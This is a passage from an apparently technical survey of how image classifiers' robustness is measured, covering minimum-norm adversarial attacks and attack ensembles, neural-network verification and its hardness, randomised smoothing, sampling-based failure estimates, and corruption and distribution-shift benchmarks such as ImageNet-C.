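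1. Estimate the distance to the class boundary as if the classifier were linear, by dividing the lead by the dual norm of its gradient. Set ε to the size of the current change plus this estimate.
2. Move the image in the direction that reduces the lead, and project it back to within ε of the original.
3. If the model has not failed yet, repeat from step 1.
4. After the first failure, reduce ε by a fraction γ whenever the current image fools the model, and increase it by γ whenever it does not. Keep moving the image as in step 2.
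5. Make γ smaller as the run goes on, so that the image settles near the boundary, and return the smallest change that fooled the model.

If γ is 0.1 and the attack has just succeeded with a change of size 2, it next tries 1.8. If that fails, it tries 1.98.

On three robust CIFAR-10 networks, with tuned settings, the attack needed 14 to 22 queries in ℓ∞ to get within 10% of the median distance it found after 1,000 queries. On one MNIST network in ℓ1, it needed 631. These counts are relative to the attack's own final result, which may be too large if the search settled in a local optimum.

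An attack can also approach the boundary from the other side. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) started from a picture that the model already put in a different class from the original. They bisected the line between the two pictures to find the boundary, then followed the boundary towards the original. They reasoned that gradients are most likely to be reliable near the boundary, even in a model that masks them elsewhere. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, their attack found a median ℓ2 distance of 1.15, while a widely used attack from 2016 found 3.24, which would have made the network look nearly three times as robust.

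Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared 102 implementations of 20 such attacks on nine models, allowing each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For each image they took the smallest distance any attack found, and scored every attack by how closely its curve matched the curve of these best results. No attack reached 100%. On CIFAR-10 the top scores were 98.4% in ℓ0, 93.2% in ℓ1, 92.9% in ℓ2 and 97.6% in ℓ∞, each from a different attack.

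The software mattered as much as the choice of attack. In ℓ1, APGD scored 90.9% with its original code but about 26% in another library, where the default of five random starts instead of one used up the allowed passes. A popular library's version of the boundary-following attack fooled the CIFAR-10 models on only 38% to 43% of images, even with no limit on the size of the change. A robustness curve may therefore look high because of a default setting in the attack code.

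### Half-distortion, an early single number

*RoBIC* (2021) was an early attempt to sum up the curve quickly in one number. It rests on the observation that accuracy under attack falls roughly exponentially as the distortion D grows:

accuracy(D) = accuracy(0) · e^(−λD)

Here D is the root-mean-square change in pixel values on the scale from 0 to 255. The half-distortion, ln 2 ÷ λ, is the D at which accuracy falls to half its clean value. Across the models and attacks tested, the exponential fitted the measured curves with an average R² of 99%.

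If accuracy curves were exactly exponential, two models with equal clean accuracy would rank in the same order at every perturbation size, and half-distortion and mean distance would also give that order. The curves in the four-input example aren't exponential. A loses half its accuracy at 2 and B at 6, so B is three times as robust by half-distortion, although A has the larger mean distance. An exponential can fit well on average across models and still fit a particular model badly.

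RoBIC uses one attack based on gradients and another that uses only the predicted class, and reports a half-distortion for each. Under the gradient attack, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.10 and an adversarially trained one scored 2.56. The two attacks often rank networks differently. AlexNet was more robust than the newer SEResNeXt50 against the gradient attack (0.19 against 0.12) but much less robust against the class-only attack (2.17 against 5.01). RoBIC was only slightly faster than RobustBench, taking 43 seconds per ImageNet image on ResNet-50 compared with 48.

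### Attack ensembles and the attack frontier

Scionis and colleagues built their ensembles, or combinations of attacks, from minimum-norm attacks, so they can also rank defences by their whole curves. They used 17 of the study's 30 defences to choose the attacks and the other 13 to check the choice, with 1,000 images for each defence.

Their pool held seven attacks, including a new version of APGD that adjusts ε during the run. Most could also start from random points, and all could aim at each of the nine likeliest wrong classes. The smallest distance that any run finds for each image gives the attack frontier, the lowest curve the pool can produce. The Attack Optimality Index (AOI), which follows the AttackBench score, measures how close an attack or ensemble comes to it:

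AOI = (c · ε_max − area of the attack's curve) ÷ (c · ε_max − area of the frontier)

Here c is the clean accuracy and ε_max is the perturbation size at which the frontier reaches zero. Both areas are measured up to ε_max. Model A has frontier distances of 2, 2, 12 and 12. If an attack finds a distance of 4 instead of 2 on the first input, the attack's area is 7.5 and the frontier's is 7, so the attack's AOI is (12 − 7.5) ÷ (12 − 7) = 0.9.

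Scionis and colleagues built ensembles with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, where a query is one forward or backward pass. Each larger ensemble extends the smaller one, so a tester can stop early and resume later. On the held-out defences, going from 4,000 to 12,000 queries raised the average AOI from 97.8% to 98.9% in ℓ1, from 98.8% to 99.6% in ℓ2 and from 99.3% to 99.6% in ℓ∞. The averages for the held-out defences and for those used to choose the attacks never differed by more than 0.4 points, so the choice of attacks carried over well to new models.

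The next table shows how many of the 13 held-out defences the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on. The last column compares average robust accuracy at the usual ε, where a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Norm | Whole curve, 4,000 queries | Whole curve, 12,000 queries | Customary ε, 12,000 queries | Ensemble's robust accuracy at that ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 8 | 13 | 10 | 0.6 points lower |
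| ℓ2 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 9 | 10 | 5 | 0.2 points higher |

AutoAttack doesn't produce a curve, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten values of ε per model and joined the results with straight lines. The whole-curve columns depend partly on this approximation, but the comparison at the customary ε does not. At that ε, the ensembles are clearly stronger in ℓ2. On one ImageNet model, AutoAttack reduced robust accuracy to 20.3% at ε = 3, and the largest ensemble reduced it to 15.5%. In ℓ∞, AutoAttack remains slightly stronger at the ε most defences report. The ensembles also cover ℓ0, for which there is no AutoAttack comparison.

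### Ranking defences by the whole curve

Rankings of these defences changed a great deal with ε. When Scionis and colleagues ranked them by AutoAttack's results at the ten sizes, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in ℓ2, and all 10 ImageNet models moved at least two places in ℓ∞. Beyond the customary ε, however, they saw only one pair of models' curves cross in ℓ∞. Most of the movement in ℓ∞ therefore probably happens at smaller sizes, where differences in clean accuracy still matter a lot.

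To rank defences without choosing an ε, they defined a defence frontier. For each image it takes the largest minimum distance achieved by any model in the pool, as if the best model for each image could be used in turn. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is

DOI = area under the model's curve ÷ area under the defence frontier

If the pool contains only models A and B, the frontier distances are 6, 6, 12 and 12, with a mean of 9. A's DOI is 7 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.78 and B's is 6 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.67. Adding a third model with distances 12, 12, 2 and 2 would raise the frontier's mean to 12, lowering A's DOI to 0.58 and B's to 0.50. A would still score higher than B because the index divides every model's area by the same number, so within one norm the DOI always ranks models by their mean minimum distance.

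The DOI removes the choice of ε by giving every perturbation size equal weight, up to the size at which the last image on the frontier fails. It can therefore rank models differently from robust accuracy at the size a developer cares about. In ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, a model trained against ℓ∞ attacks kept 70.3% robust accuracy at the customary ε of 0.5, while one trained against three norms at once kept 58.9%. Their curves cross at a larger ε, and the second model has a slightly higher DOI, 60.4% compared with 59.5%. Scionis and colleagues advise practitioners to consider which perturbation sizes matter for their use.

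The rankings hardly depended on the query budget. In six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset, the order was the same at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries, and the other two showed only a tie or small swaps. A developer can often reject a new defence after only 4,000 queries. More queries can only lower its curve, so if that curve lies below an established defence's curve at 12,000 queries, finishing the test cannot reverse the result, though a new and stronger attack on the established defence could.

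An AOI near 100% means that an ensemble is close to the best result of its pool, but that result may be far from the true minimum distance. Pintor and colleagues warned in 2021 that most attacks are small variations of the same technique and tend to fail together. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the 2026 pool cannot faithfully test defences that mask their gradients or contain steps without usable ones, because all its attacks use gradients. The DOI has the same weakness, and its values also change with the pool of models. It gives a separate ranking for each norm, and these rankings can disagree.

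The ensembles need 4,000 queries per image to compute the whole curve, while AutoAttack can need over 7,000 for a single point. But computing the curve for 1,000 images still takes 4 million passes per norm, compared with 1,000 passes for plain accuracy. Choosing the attacks also took a lot of computation beforehand, because every attack in the pool had to run on the reference models.

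## Proving that no failure exists

When every attack on an image fails, a better attack might still succeed. A certificate removes that doubt for one image, one norm and one ε. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which a tester has such a proof. It bounds robust accuracy from below, while attacks bound it from above:

certified accuracy ≤ ρ(ε) ≤ accuracy under attack

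In the earlier PGD example, 500 of 1,000 images survived the attack. If a program proves that 350 of those 500 are safe, robust accuracy is between 35% and 50%, and 150 images remain undecided.

A verifier is a program that searches for certificates. A complete verifier, given enough time, always returns either a certificate or an adversarial example. An incomplete one may return neither. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) notes that a complete method can also find the minimum distance by bisection. If the model is safe at ε = 4 but not at ε = 8, the tester tries 6 next, and so on. Ten such runs narrow the range by a factor of about 1,000.

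### Why exact answers are hard

Most of this work concerns ReLU networks, in which each neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z). The neuron is active if z is positive and inactive otherwise. Fixing every neuron's state reduces the network to a linear function, which is easy to check. But n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

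Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input within given limits makes a ReLU network's output meet given conditions, such as a wrong class getting the highest score. One forward pass is enough to check a proposed failure quickly. But an algorithm that could quickly find a failure or show that none exists, for every network, would also lead to quick solutions for every other problem in the large class NP. Most computer scientists believe that this is impossible (P ≠ NP).

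The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. A 3-SAT puzzle has variables that can be true (1) or false (0), and clauses such as "a or b or not c". The task is to find values that make every clause true. For a clause whose three terms have values q₁, q₂ and q₃, one ReLU neuron is enough to compute

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

With a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, the terms are 1, 0 and 0, so y = 1. With a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, all three terms are 0, so y = 0. The network adds the y values of all the clauses, and the total equals the number of clauses only if every clause is true. Additional neurons keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A fast way to tell whether such a network can reach the full total would therefore also be a fast way to solve any 3-SAT puzzle.

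Even approximating the minimum distance can be hard. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the network's size can always return a certified distance within a factor of (1 − o(1)) · ln n of the true minimum in ℓ1. Here n is the number of neurons, and o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows. The logarithm is about 9 for 10,000 neurons and about 14 for a million.

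Both theorems concern the worst case over all ReLU networks, and the second covers only ℓ1. They leave several possibilities open:

- A verifier can be fast on the networks that people actually train, which don't encode logic puzzles.
- A fast method can return a lower bound that is always valid but sometimes far too small.
- A fast estimate can be accurate on typical networks and wrong on others. CLEVER is an estimate of this kind, and comes without a certificate.
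- Developers can choose networks that are easy to check, of which the linear classifier is the extreme case.

If P ≠ NP, no test can be exact, fast and applicable to every ReLU network. A test could still be fast and nearly always right on the models developers care about, but nobody could prove it right for all networks.

### Bounds on a two-neuron network

Interval bound propagation is the least compute-intensive way to look for a certificate. For each neuron, the verifier computes a lower and an upper limit that hold for every allowed input. This takes roughly twice the arithmetic of a forward pass, which computes one value per neuron.

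Consider a network with a single input x and two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

lead = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂

The network fails if the correct class's lead over its only rival drops to zero or below. The original input is x = 0, and the attacker may change it by up to ε = 1. The interval calculation goes as follows:

1. The input lies between −1 and 1.
2. The first neuron receives a value between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1.
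3. The second neuron also receives a value between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1.
4. The lead is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5 and at most 1.5 − 0 − 0 = 1.5.

The lower limit is negative, so the verifier cannot certify the input, even though the network is safe. The sum h₁ + h₂ equals the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1, so the lead never falls below 0.5. The bound became loose in step 4, where the calculation let both neurons reach 1 at once, which would require x to be both 1 and −1. The intervals give the range of each neuron's value but not how the values depend on each other.

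The interval limit on the lead is 1.5 − 2ε, which certifies the input for any ε below 0.75. The true minimum distance is 1.5, twice that. In a deep network, the error in one layer widens the intervals that enter the next, and the final limits can be too loose to prove anything.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound tightens the limits by splitting the problem into cases. In the example, the verifier can handle positive and negative values of x separately.

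| Inputs considered | h₁ | h₂ | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 1.5 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

In each half, one neuron is inactive and the lead is at least 0.5. The two halves cover every allowed input, so the network is safe. If the limit for one half had still been negative, the verifier would have split that half again or searched it for an adversarial example. Every split can double the number of cases, so in the worst case the verifier still has to check all 2ⁿ combinations. In practice, many neurons keep the same state for all allowed inputs and need no split. Katz and colleagues found that their verifier, Reluplex, could ignore or discard many neurons during its search.

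Better limits also reduce the number of splits. Weng and colleagues enclosed each undecided neuron between two sloping lines. If its input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

u/(u − l) · z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l)

In the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so h₁ is at most 0.5 · (x + 1) and h₂ is at most 0.5 · (−x + 1). When the verifier adds these limits, the x cancels and the sum is at most 1. This proves that the lead is at least 0.5 without any splitting. The lines preserve each neuron's dependence on the input, which the intervals lost. They still leave a gap at each undecided neuron (at z = 0 the upper line is at 0.5 and the true value is 0), and these gaps add up over many layers too.

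On small networks, where Reluplex could find the exact minimum distance, that distance was two to three times the one these linear bounds certified. Computing the bounds took less than a ten-thousandth of the time Reluplex needed. For networks of up to seven layers and more than 10,000 neurons, it took tens of seconds on a single processor core. Theory does not guarantee this ratio of two to three, and for larger networks there was no exact answer to compare with.

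### What verifiers can solve today

Since 2020, verifier developers have competed each year in VNN-COMP. Each test case consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one, and scores zero if it runs out of time.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 instances with time limits totaling 132 hours, an average of about 141 seconds per instance. The largest network had 138 million parameters, but many had fewer than 100,000. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. The runner-up was Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant.

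α,β-CROWN had also won in 2025, when it solved 2,575 of the 2,699 instances in the main track, about 95%. "Solved" means that it found either a proof or a counterexample. That figure owes a lot to small networks, since 1,080 of the instances involved sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. The next table gives α,β-CROWN's results on five sets of instances from Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The vision transformers, networks that process a picture as a series of patches, were in a second track.

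| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per instance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 100% |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 100% |
| TinyImageNet pictures | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-100 pictures | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10 pictures, vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 62.5% |

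Verifying the collision-avoidance networks has become much faster. Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex and tested it on these networks, which have 300 neurons each. Early verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 instances within the time limit of just under two minutes.

Another set contained 100 random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, which the proposer had turned into ReLU networks much as in the hardness proof. Three tools solved all of them. NP-completeness therefore doesn't make every instance hard, even among networks that encode logic puzzles.

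A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The vision transformers are tiny, yet more than a third of their instances remained unsolved, even though the test allowed changes of only 1/255 in ℓ∞, an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 limit. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 instances for the network with 138 million parameters, but in some of them the attacker could change only one pixel.

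These shares are not certified accuracies, because the proposers filtered the images. For the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets, they removed images that a simple linear bound could already certify. For the vision transformers, they also removed images on which PGD could fool the model. Of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, α,β-CROWN proved 100 safe, found counterexamples for 29 and left 71 undecided. Together, the proofs and counterexamples place the robust share of this selection between 50% and 85.5%.

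A certificate also depends on correct software. One set of instances in 2025 contained counterexamples designed to evade standard attacks. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in all 50 cases, but another tool reported proofs for 12 of them and a third tool for 18. Rounding can also cause errors, because many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while a computer running the network rounds at every step. The organisers found counterexamples in 2025 that worked on one machine but not on another. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues specified a single version of the software used for checking. They acknowledge that this makes borderline verdicts reproducible but does not make them valid on every machine.

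### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier from the original network. To classify an image, the new classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, runs the original network on each copy, and returns the most frequent answer. This doesn't require analysing the network's neurons, so it works with any architecture and size.

Suppose the network gives the answer A on a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half. Then the smoothed classifier keeps the answer A for every ℓ2 change smaller than

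R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. The formula comes from the worst case, in which the original network has a flat boundary, like a linear classifier's. No other boundary shape with the same p lets an attacker succeed with a smaller change. Noise along any one direction has standard deviation σ, so if a share p of the copies falls on A's side of a flat boundary, the boundary is σ · Φ⁻¹(p) away. An attacker who moves the image by less than that leaves more than half of the copies on A's side.

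The tester can't compute p exactly, so they use a lower confidence bound from a sample. With σ = 0.25 and a lower bound of 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58, which exceeds the customary ℓ2 limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, who proved this radius in 2019, used 100 noisy copies to pick the most likely class and another 100,000 to estimate p, with a 0.1% chance of overestimating it. These numbers are now standard. Each copy takes one forward pass, so a certificate takes about 13 times as many passes as AutoAttack's highest count. Cohen and his colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 with a full-size ResNet-50.

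A finite sample limits the radius even if the network gives the same answer on every copy. A tester who sees n identical answers and accepts a chance α of being wrong can only conclude that p is at least α^(1/n). The table shows the largest possible radius for σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001.

| Noisy copies | Lower bound on p if all agree | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 |
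| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 1.09 |

Running ten times as many passes adds only about 0.15 to the radius. Raising σ increases the radius proportionally, but stronger noise hides more of the picture, so the network makes more mistakes and p falls.

This limit matters for ℓ∞ attacks. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255 moves the picture an ℓ2 distance of 8/255 × √3,072 ≈ 1.74. Guaranteeing safety over that distance with 100,000 copies would require a σ of at least 0.46, even if all the copies agreed. The radius of 0.58 guarantees safety only against ℓ∞ changes of up to about 2.7/255.

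The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network, which may still fail after a tiny change. A developer who wants the guarantee has to deploy the smoothed version and run the network many times for every prediction. The smoothed classifier answers by a vote over noisy copies of the image, and a small change to the image can move only a limited share of that vote. Sampling can therefore prove something about the smoothed classifier's worst case, although random trials on an ordinary network reveal very little about the worst case.

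### Certified and attacked accuracy compared

In April 2026, the leading RobustBench model for CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 73.71% when tested with attacks that made ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. Certified accuracies at the same limit are much lower. In 2022, Zhang, Jiang, He and Wang reported 40.06%, well above earlier certified results, for a network whose neurons compute ℓ∞ distances instead of weighted sums.

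Missed adversarial examples probably explain little of the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, because stronger attacks have rarely lowered AutoAttack's scores on RobustBench by much. Most of the gap comes from comparing different networks. Developers who want certificates train their networks to keep the computed bounds tight, or choose designs with a small Lipschitz constant. These constraints leave the network less freedom to fit the data, so it classifies fewer images correctly even without an attack. When both measurements are made on a single network trained this way, they can nearly agree. On the small CIFAR-10 network from RobustBench, they were within half a point of each other.

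For a large network trained only to resist attacks, the bounds are usually too loose and branch and bound runs out of time. Its certified accuracy may then be near zero even if it is robust on most images. A low certified accuracy can therefore result from the verifier's limits as easily as from a weakness in the network, and ranking models by certified accuracy favours those that are easy to analyse. A developer choosing between the two CIFAR-10 models has to weigh a proven accuracy of 40% against an accuracy of 74% under known attacks.

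## Measuring average failure by sampling and fixed test sets

Attacks and certificates both concern the worst allowed change. Accidental changes such as fog or camera noise are rarely the worst possible ones, so a developer who expects no attacker may only need to know how often the model fails, which takes far less computation to measure.

### Estimating a failure rate

The tester first chooses a distribution of changes, for example noise that shifts each pixel by a random amount up to 8/255. The tester then draws n changed inputs, runs the model once on each, and computes

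estimated failure rate = number of failures ÷ n

If 30 of 3,000 inputs fail, the estimate is 1%, with a 95% margin of about 0.36 points either way. If none fail, the true rate may still be above zero. A model with failure rate p gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

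(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

If 3,000 trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 0.1%. The trials can be noisy copies of one image, which gives the failure rate for that image, or one noisy copy of each of 3,000 test images, which gives the average over the test set.

The number of trials needed doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of pixels, and 3,000 passes is less than half of what AutoAttack can need for one image. But showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes 3 million trials. A low rate also gives little protection against someone who can keep trying, as users of language models can. At a failure rate of 0.1%, 1,000 independent tries have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure.

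### Random noise and the worst case

For a linear classifier, average-case and worst-case robustness can be far apart. Let D be the ℓ2 length of the smallest change that makes the classifier fail on a given image. Only the part of a change that lies along the weight vector affects the score, so an attacker puts the whole change there. Gaussian noise spreads over all d pixel values. If its standard deviation is σ per value, its total length is about σ√d, but its standard deviation along the weight vector is only σ. The noise therefore has to be about √d times as long as D before a typical push along the weight vector reaches D. For a CIFAR-10 image, d = 3,072, so the noise has to be about 55 times as long.

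The share of noisy copies that fail is Φ(−D ÷ σ), where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution below t. With d = 3,072 this gives:

| Length of the noise | Share of noisy copies that fail |
|---|---|
| D | about 10⁻⁶⁶⁹ |
| 10 × D | about 1 in 67 million |
| 18 × D | about 0.1% |
| 55 × D | about 16% |

With noise ten times as long as the smallest harmful change, 3,000 trials would almost certainly show no failure.

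*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves the √d factor for linear classifiers and uniform noise. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends the result to an attacker who picks the best change within m randomly chosen directions, which lowers the factor to about √(d/m). With 250 of the 3,072 directions, the attacker needs a change only about 3.5 times as large as D.

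Under an ℓ∞ limit, the gap also depends on the weights. An attacker pushes every pixel in the harmful direction, while random pushes on different pixels mostly cancel. If only one pixel has a nonzero weight, nothing cancels and random noise is almost as harmful as an attack. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) therefore derives the √d factor for randomly chosen weight vectors, which spread their weight over many pixels. In the paper's experiments, the resulting bounds accurately predicted the noise robustness of deep image classifiers.

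### Probabilistic robustness

A model's probabilistic robustness is the probability that its answer stays correct under random changes to the input. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared training methods by this measure on 229 models. The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in percent. The noise columns give the average share of noisy copies that the network still classifies correctly, counting only images it classifies correctly without noise.

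| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Noise up to 0.03 per pixel | Noise up to 0.12 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 0.0 | 97.64 | 47.07 |
| On random noise | 94.17 | about 0 | 99.12 | 70.48 |
| On PGD examples | 83.83 | 46.34 | 99.63 | 94.85 |

The ordinary network withstands almost all random noise of up to 0.03 but fails on every image under attack. Training on random noise improves the noise scores but doesn't help against AutoAttack. Adversarial training improves robustness to both noise and attacks, and Zhang and colleagues suggest there may be little practical need for separate training methods for random noise.

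That suggestion depends partly on which images are counted. The adversarially trained network classifies fewer clean images correctly, and the noise scores exclude the ones it gets wrong. Multiplying each noise score by clean accuracy converts it to a share of all test images. For noise up to 0.03, that share is 92.6% for the ordinary network, 93.3% for the one trained on noise and 83.5% for the adversarially trained one. For noise up to 0.12, the shares are 44.6%, 66.4% and 79.5%. A developer who expects only weak noise would therefore do better without adversarial training.

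An average can also hide a few very fragile images. Zhang and colleagues report a second score, the share of correctly classified images for which the network also classifies at least 99% of noisy copies correctly. At 0.03, the share is 89.8% for the ordinary network and 98.0% for the adversarially trained one.

### Sampling rare failures

When failures are very rare, plain sampling takes too many trials. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted a technique called multi-level splitting, which breaks one rare event into a series of common ones. It needs a number that shows how close each input is to failure. For a classifier, this can be the largest other logit minus the logit of the original class, which reaches zero when the answer changes. With their usual settings, the method works as follows:

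1. Draw 10,000 changed inputs and compute this number for each.
2. Set a level that a tenth of the inputs exceed.
3. Discard the other inputs and replace them with copies of the ones above the level.
4. Move each copy in up to 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 with a higher level until the level reaches zero, and multiply the shares that exceeded each level.

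If six rounds each keep a tenth of the inputs and 40% of the final inputs are failures, the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁶ × 0.4, or 4 in 10 million.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Verifiers had already checked 500 properties of the network and shown that 172 could be violated. Splitting found violations of all 172, typically in about three seconds each. Plain sampling with 10 billion trials took about three minutes per property and missed violations of eight. For a CIFAR-100 network with about 2 million parameters, each splitting estimate took 5 to 15 minutes.

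The method must also stop if there are no failures to find, so the tester sets a probability below which it returns zero. In one experiment this was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. Even that is far above the failure rate of 10⁻⁶⁶⁹ in the linear example, where an attacker could succeed with a change of the same length. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be unsuitable when there is an effective adversary. (Randomised smoothing does get a worst-case guarantee from sampling, but only for a smoothed classifier.)

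### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

Noise is easy to sample, but a developer may also care about snow or an out-of-focus lens. A fixed test set contains images with these changes already applied, so every model is tested on the same images and each image takes one forward pass. This makes it the closest thing to a fast, standard test of robustness.

ImageNet-C, the best-known example, applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images:

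- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and changed brightness.
- Digital: changed contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

With five severities each, they make 3.75 million images, as *WISE-ATTA* (2026) notes. The score on which AlexNet gets 100 is the mean corruption error (mCE), the average of 15 corruption errors in percent:

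CE(f, c) = [E(f, 1, c) + … + E(f, 5, c)] ÷ [E(AlexNet, 1, c) + … + E(AlexNet, 5, c)]

Here E(f, s, c) is the error rate of model f on corruption c at severity s. Suppose a model's error rates on fog at the five severities are 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, and AlexNet's are 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The model's corruption error for fog is the sum of its error rates divided by the sum of AlexNet's, which is 250 ÷ 350, or about 71%. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average.

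An average can hide large differences between corruptions. ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 includes corruption errors of 57 for brightness and 89 for frosted-glass blur. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's results, VGG-19 made fewer errors than ResNet-18 on clean images (27.6% against 30.2%) but had a worse mCE (88.9 against 84.7).

The severity levels are rough. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) notes that equal nominal levels may affect models differently, and *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the highest level because it often hides the object. The list of corruptions also lacks rotations, translations and occlusions, where something covers part of the object, according to *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019). Other test sets partly make up for the list's gaps. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports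 mCE on ImageNet-C, on a set with 10 more corruptions, and on one with 12 corruptions based on the three-dimensional layout of the scene.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also made ImageNet-P, a set of short image sequences that tests whether a model's predictions stay stable. In some sequences, for example, a photograph slides sideways one pixel at a time. The score is based on how often the predicted class changes from one frame to the next, regardless of whether the prediction is right.

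### Natural shifts and effective robustness

Other test sets use unaltered pictures that differ from the training data. *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation* (2026) gives the sizes of three: ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A.

- ImageNetV2 is a new collection of photographs, made by following the procedure for the original test set as closely as possible.
- ObjectNet shows objects in varied poses, against varied backgrounds and from varied viewpoints.
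- ImageNet-R has about 30,000 artistic renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, such as cartoons and sculptures.
- ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 sketches covering all 1,000 classes.
- ImageNet-A has 7,500 photographs from 200 classes, which its makers chose because a ResNet-50 misclassified them.

A high score on such a set may only mean that the model is good at classifying pictures in general. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two models. Model P has 80% accuracy on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, while model Q has 90% and 76%. Q is slightly more accurate on the shifted set, but its accuracy drops by 14 points between the two sets, compared with 5 for P.

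To separate the two effects, they defined effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted set − accuracy expected from the standard test

The expected value comes from a line fitted to 78 models that had no special training for robustness. If models with 80% standard accuracy usually reach 70% on the shifted set, and models with 90% usually reach 80%, then P's effective robustness is +5 points and Q's is −4.

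Taori and colleagues tested 204 models and found that most methods for improving robustness gave little or no effective robustness on natural shifts. The main exception was training on much more data, but the gains were small. On the shifts to new photo collections, the best models with standard accuracy above 76% gained 1 to 2 points, and one network trained on 300 million images gained nothing.

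Scores on artificial changes also predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2 poorly. The correlation was 0.24 for average accuracy under corruptions and −0.05 for the average drop under PGD attacks. A developer choosing a model that needs to work in a new country therefore can't rely on ImageNet-C or AutoAttack.

A training method can raise effective robustness while making a model less accurate on the same test. In one test on short video sequences, models were scored on the worst frame near a chosen one. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, but adversarially trained ResNet-50 models were on average 8.5 points less accurate on these frames than the same network without such training. Taori and colleagues call this difference in accuracy relative robustness, and regard a method as useful only if it improves both effective and relative robustness.

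ImageNet-A shows how much the choice of images affects scores. Its makers picked images that one particular network got wrong, so a low score partly reflects that selection. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that accuracy, each additional point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A.

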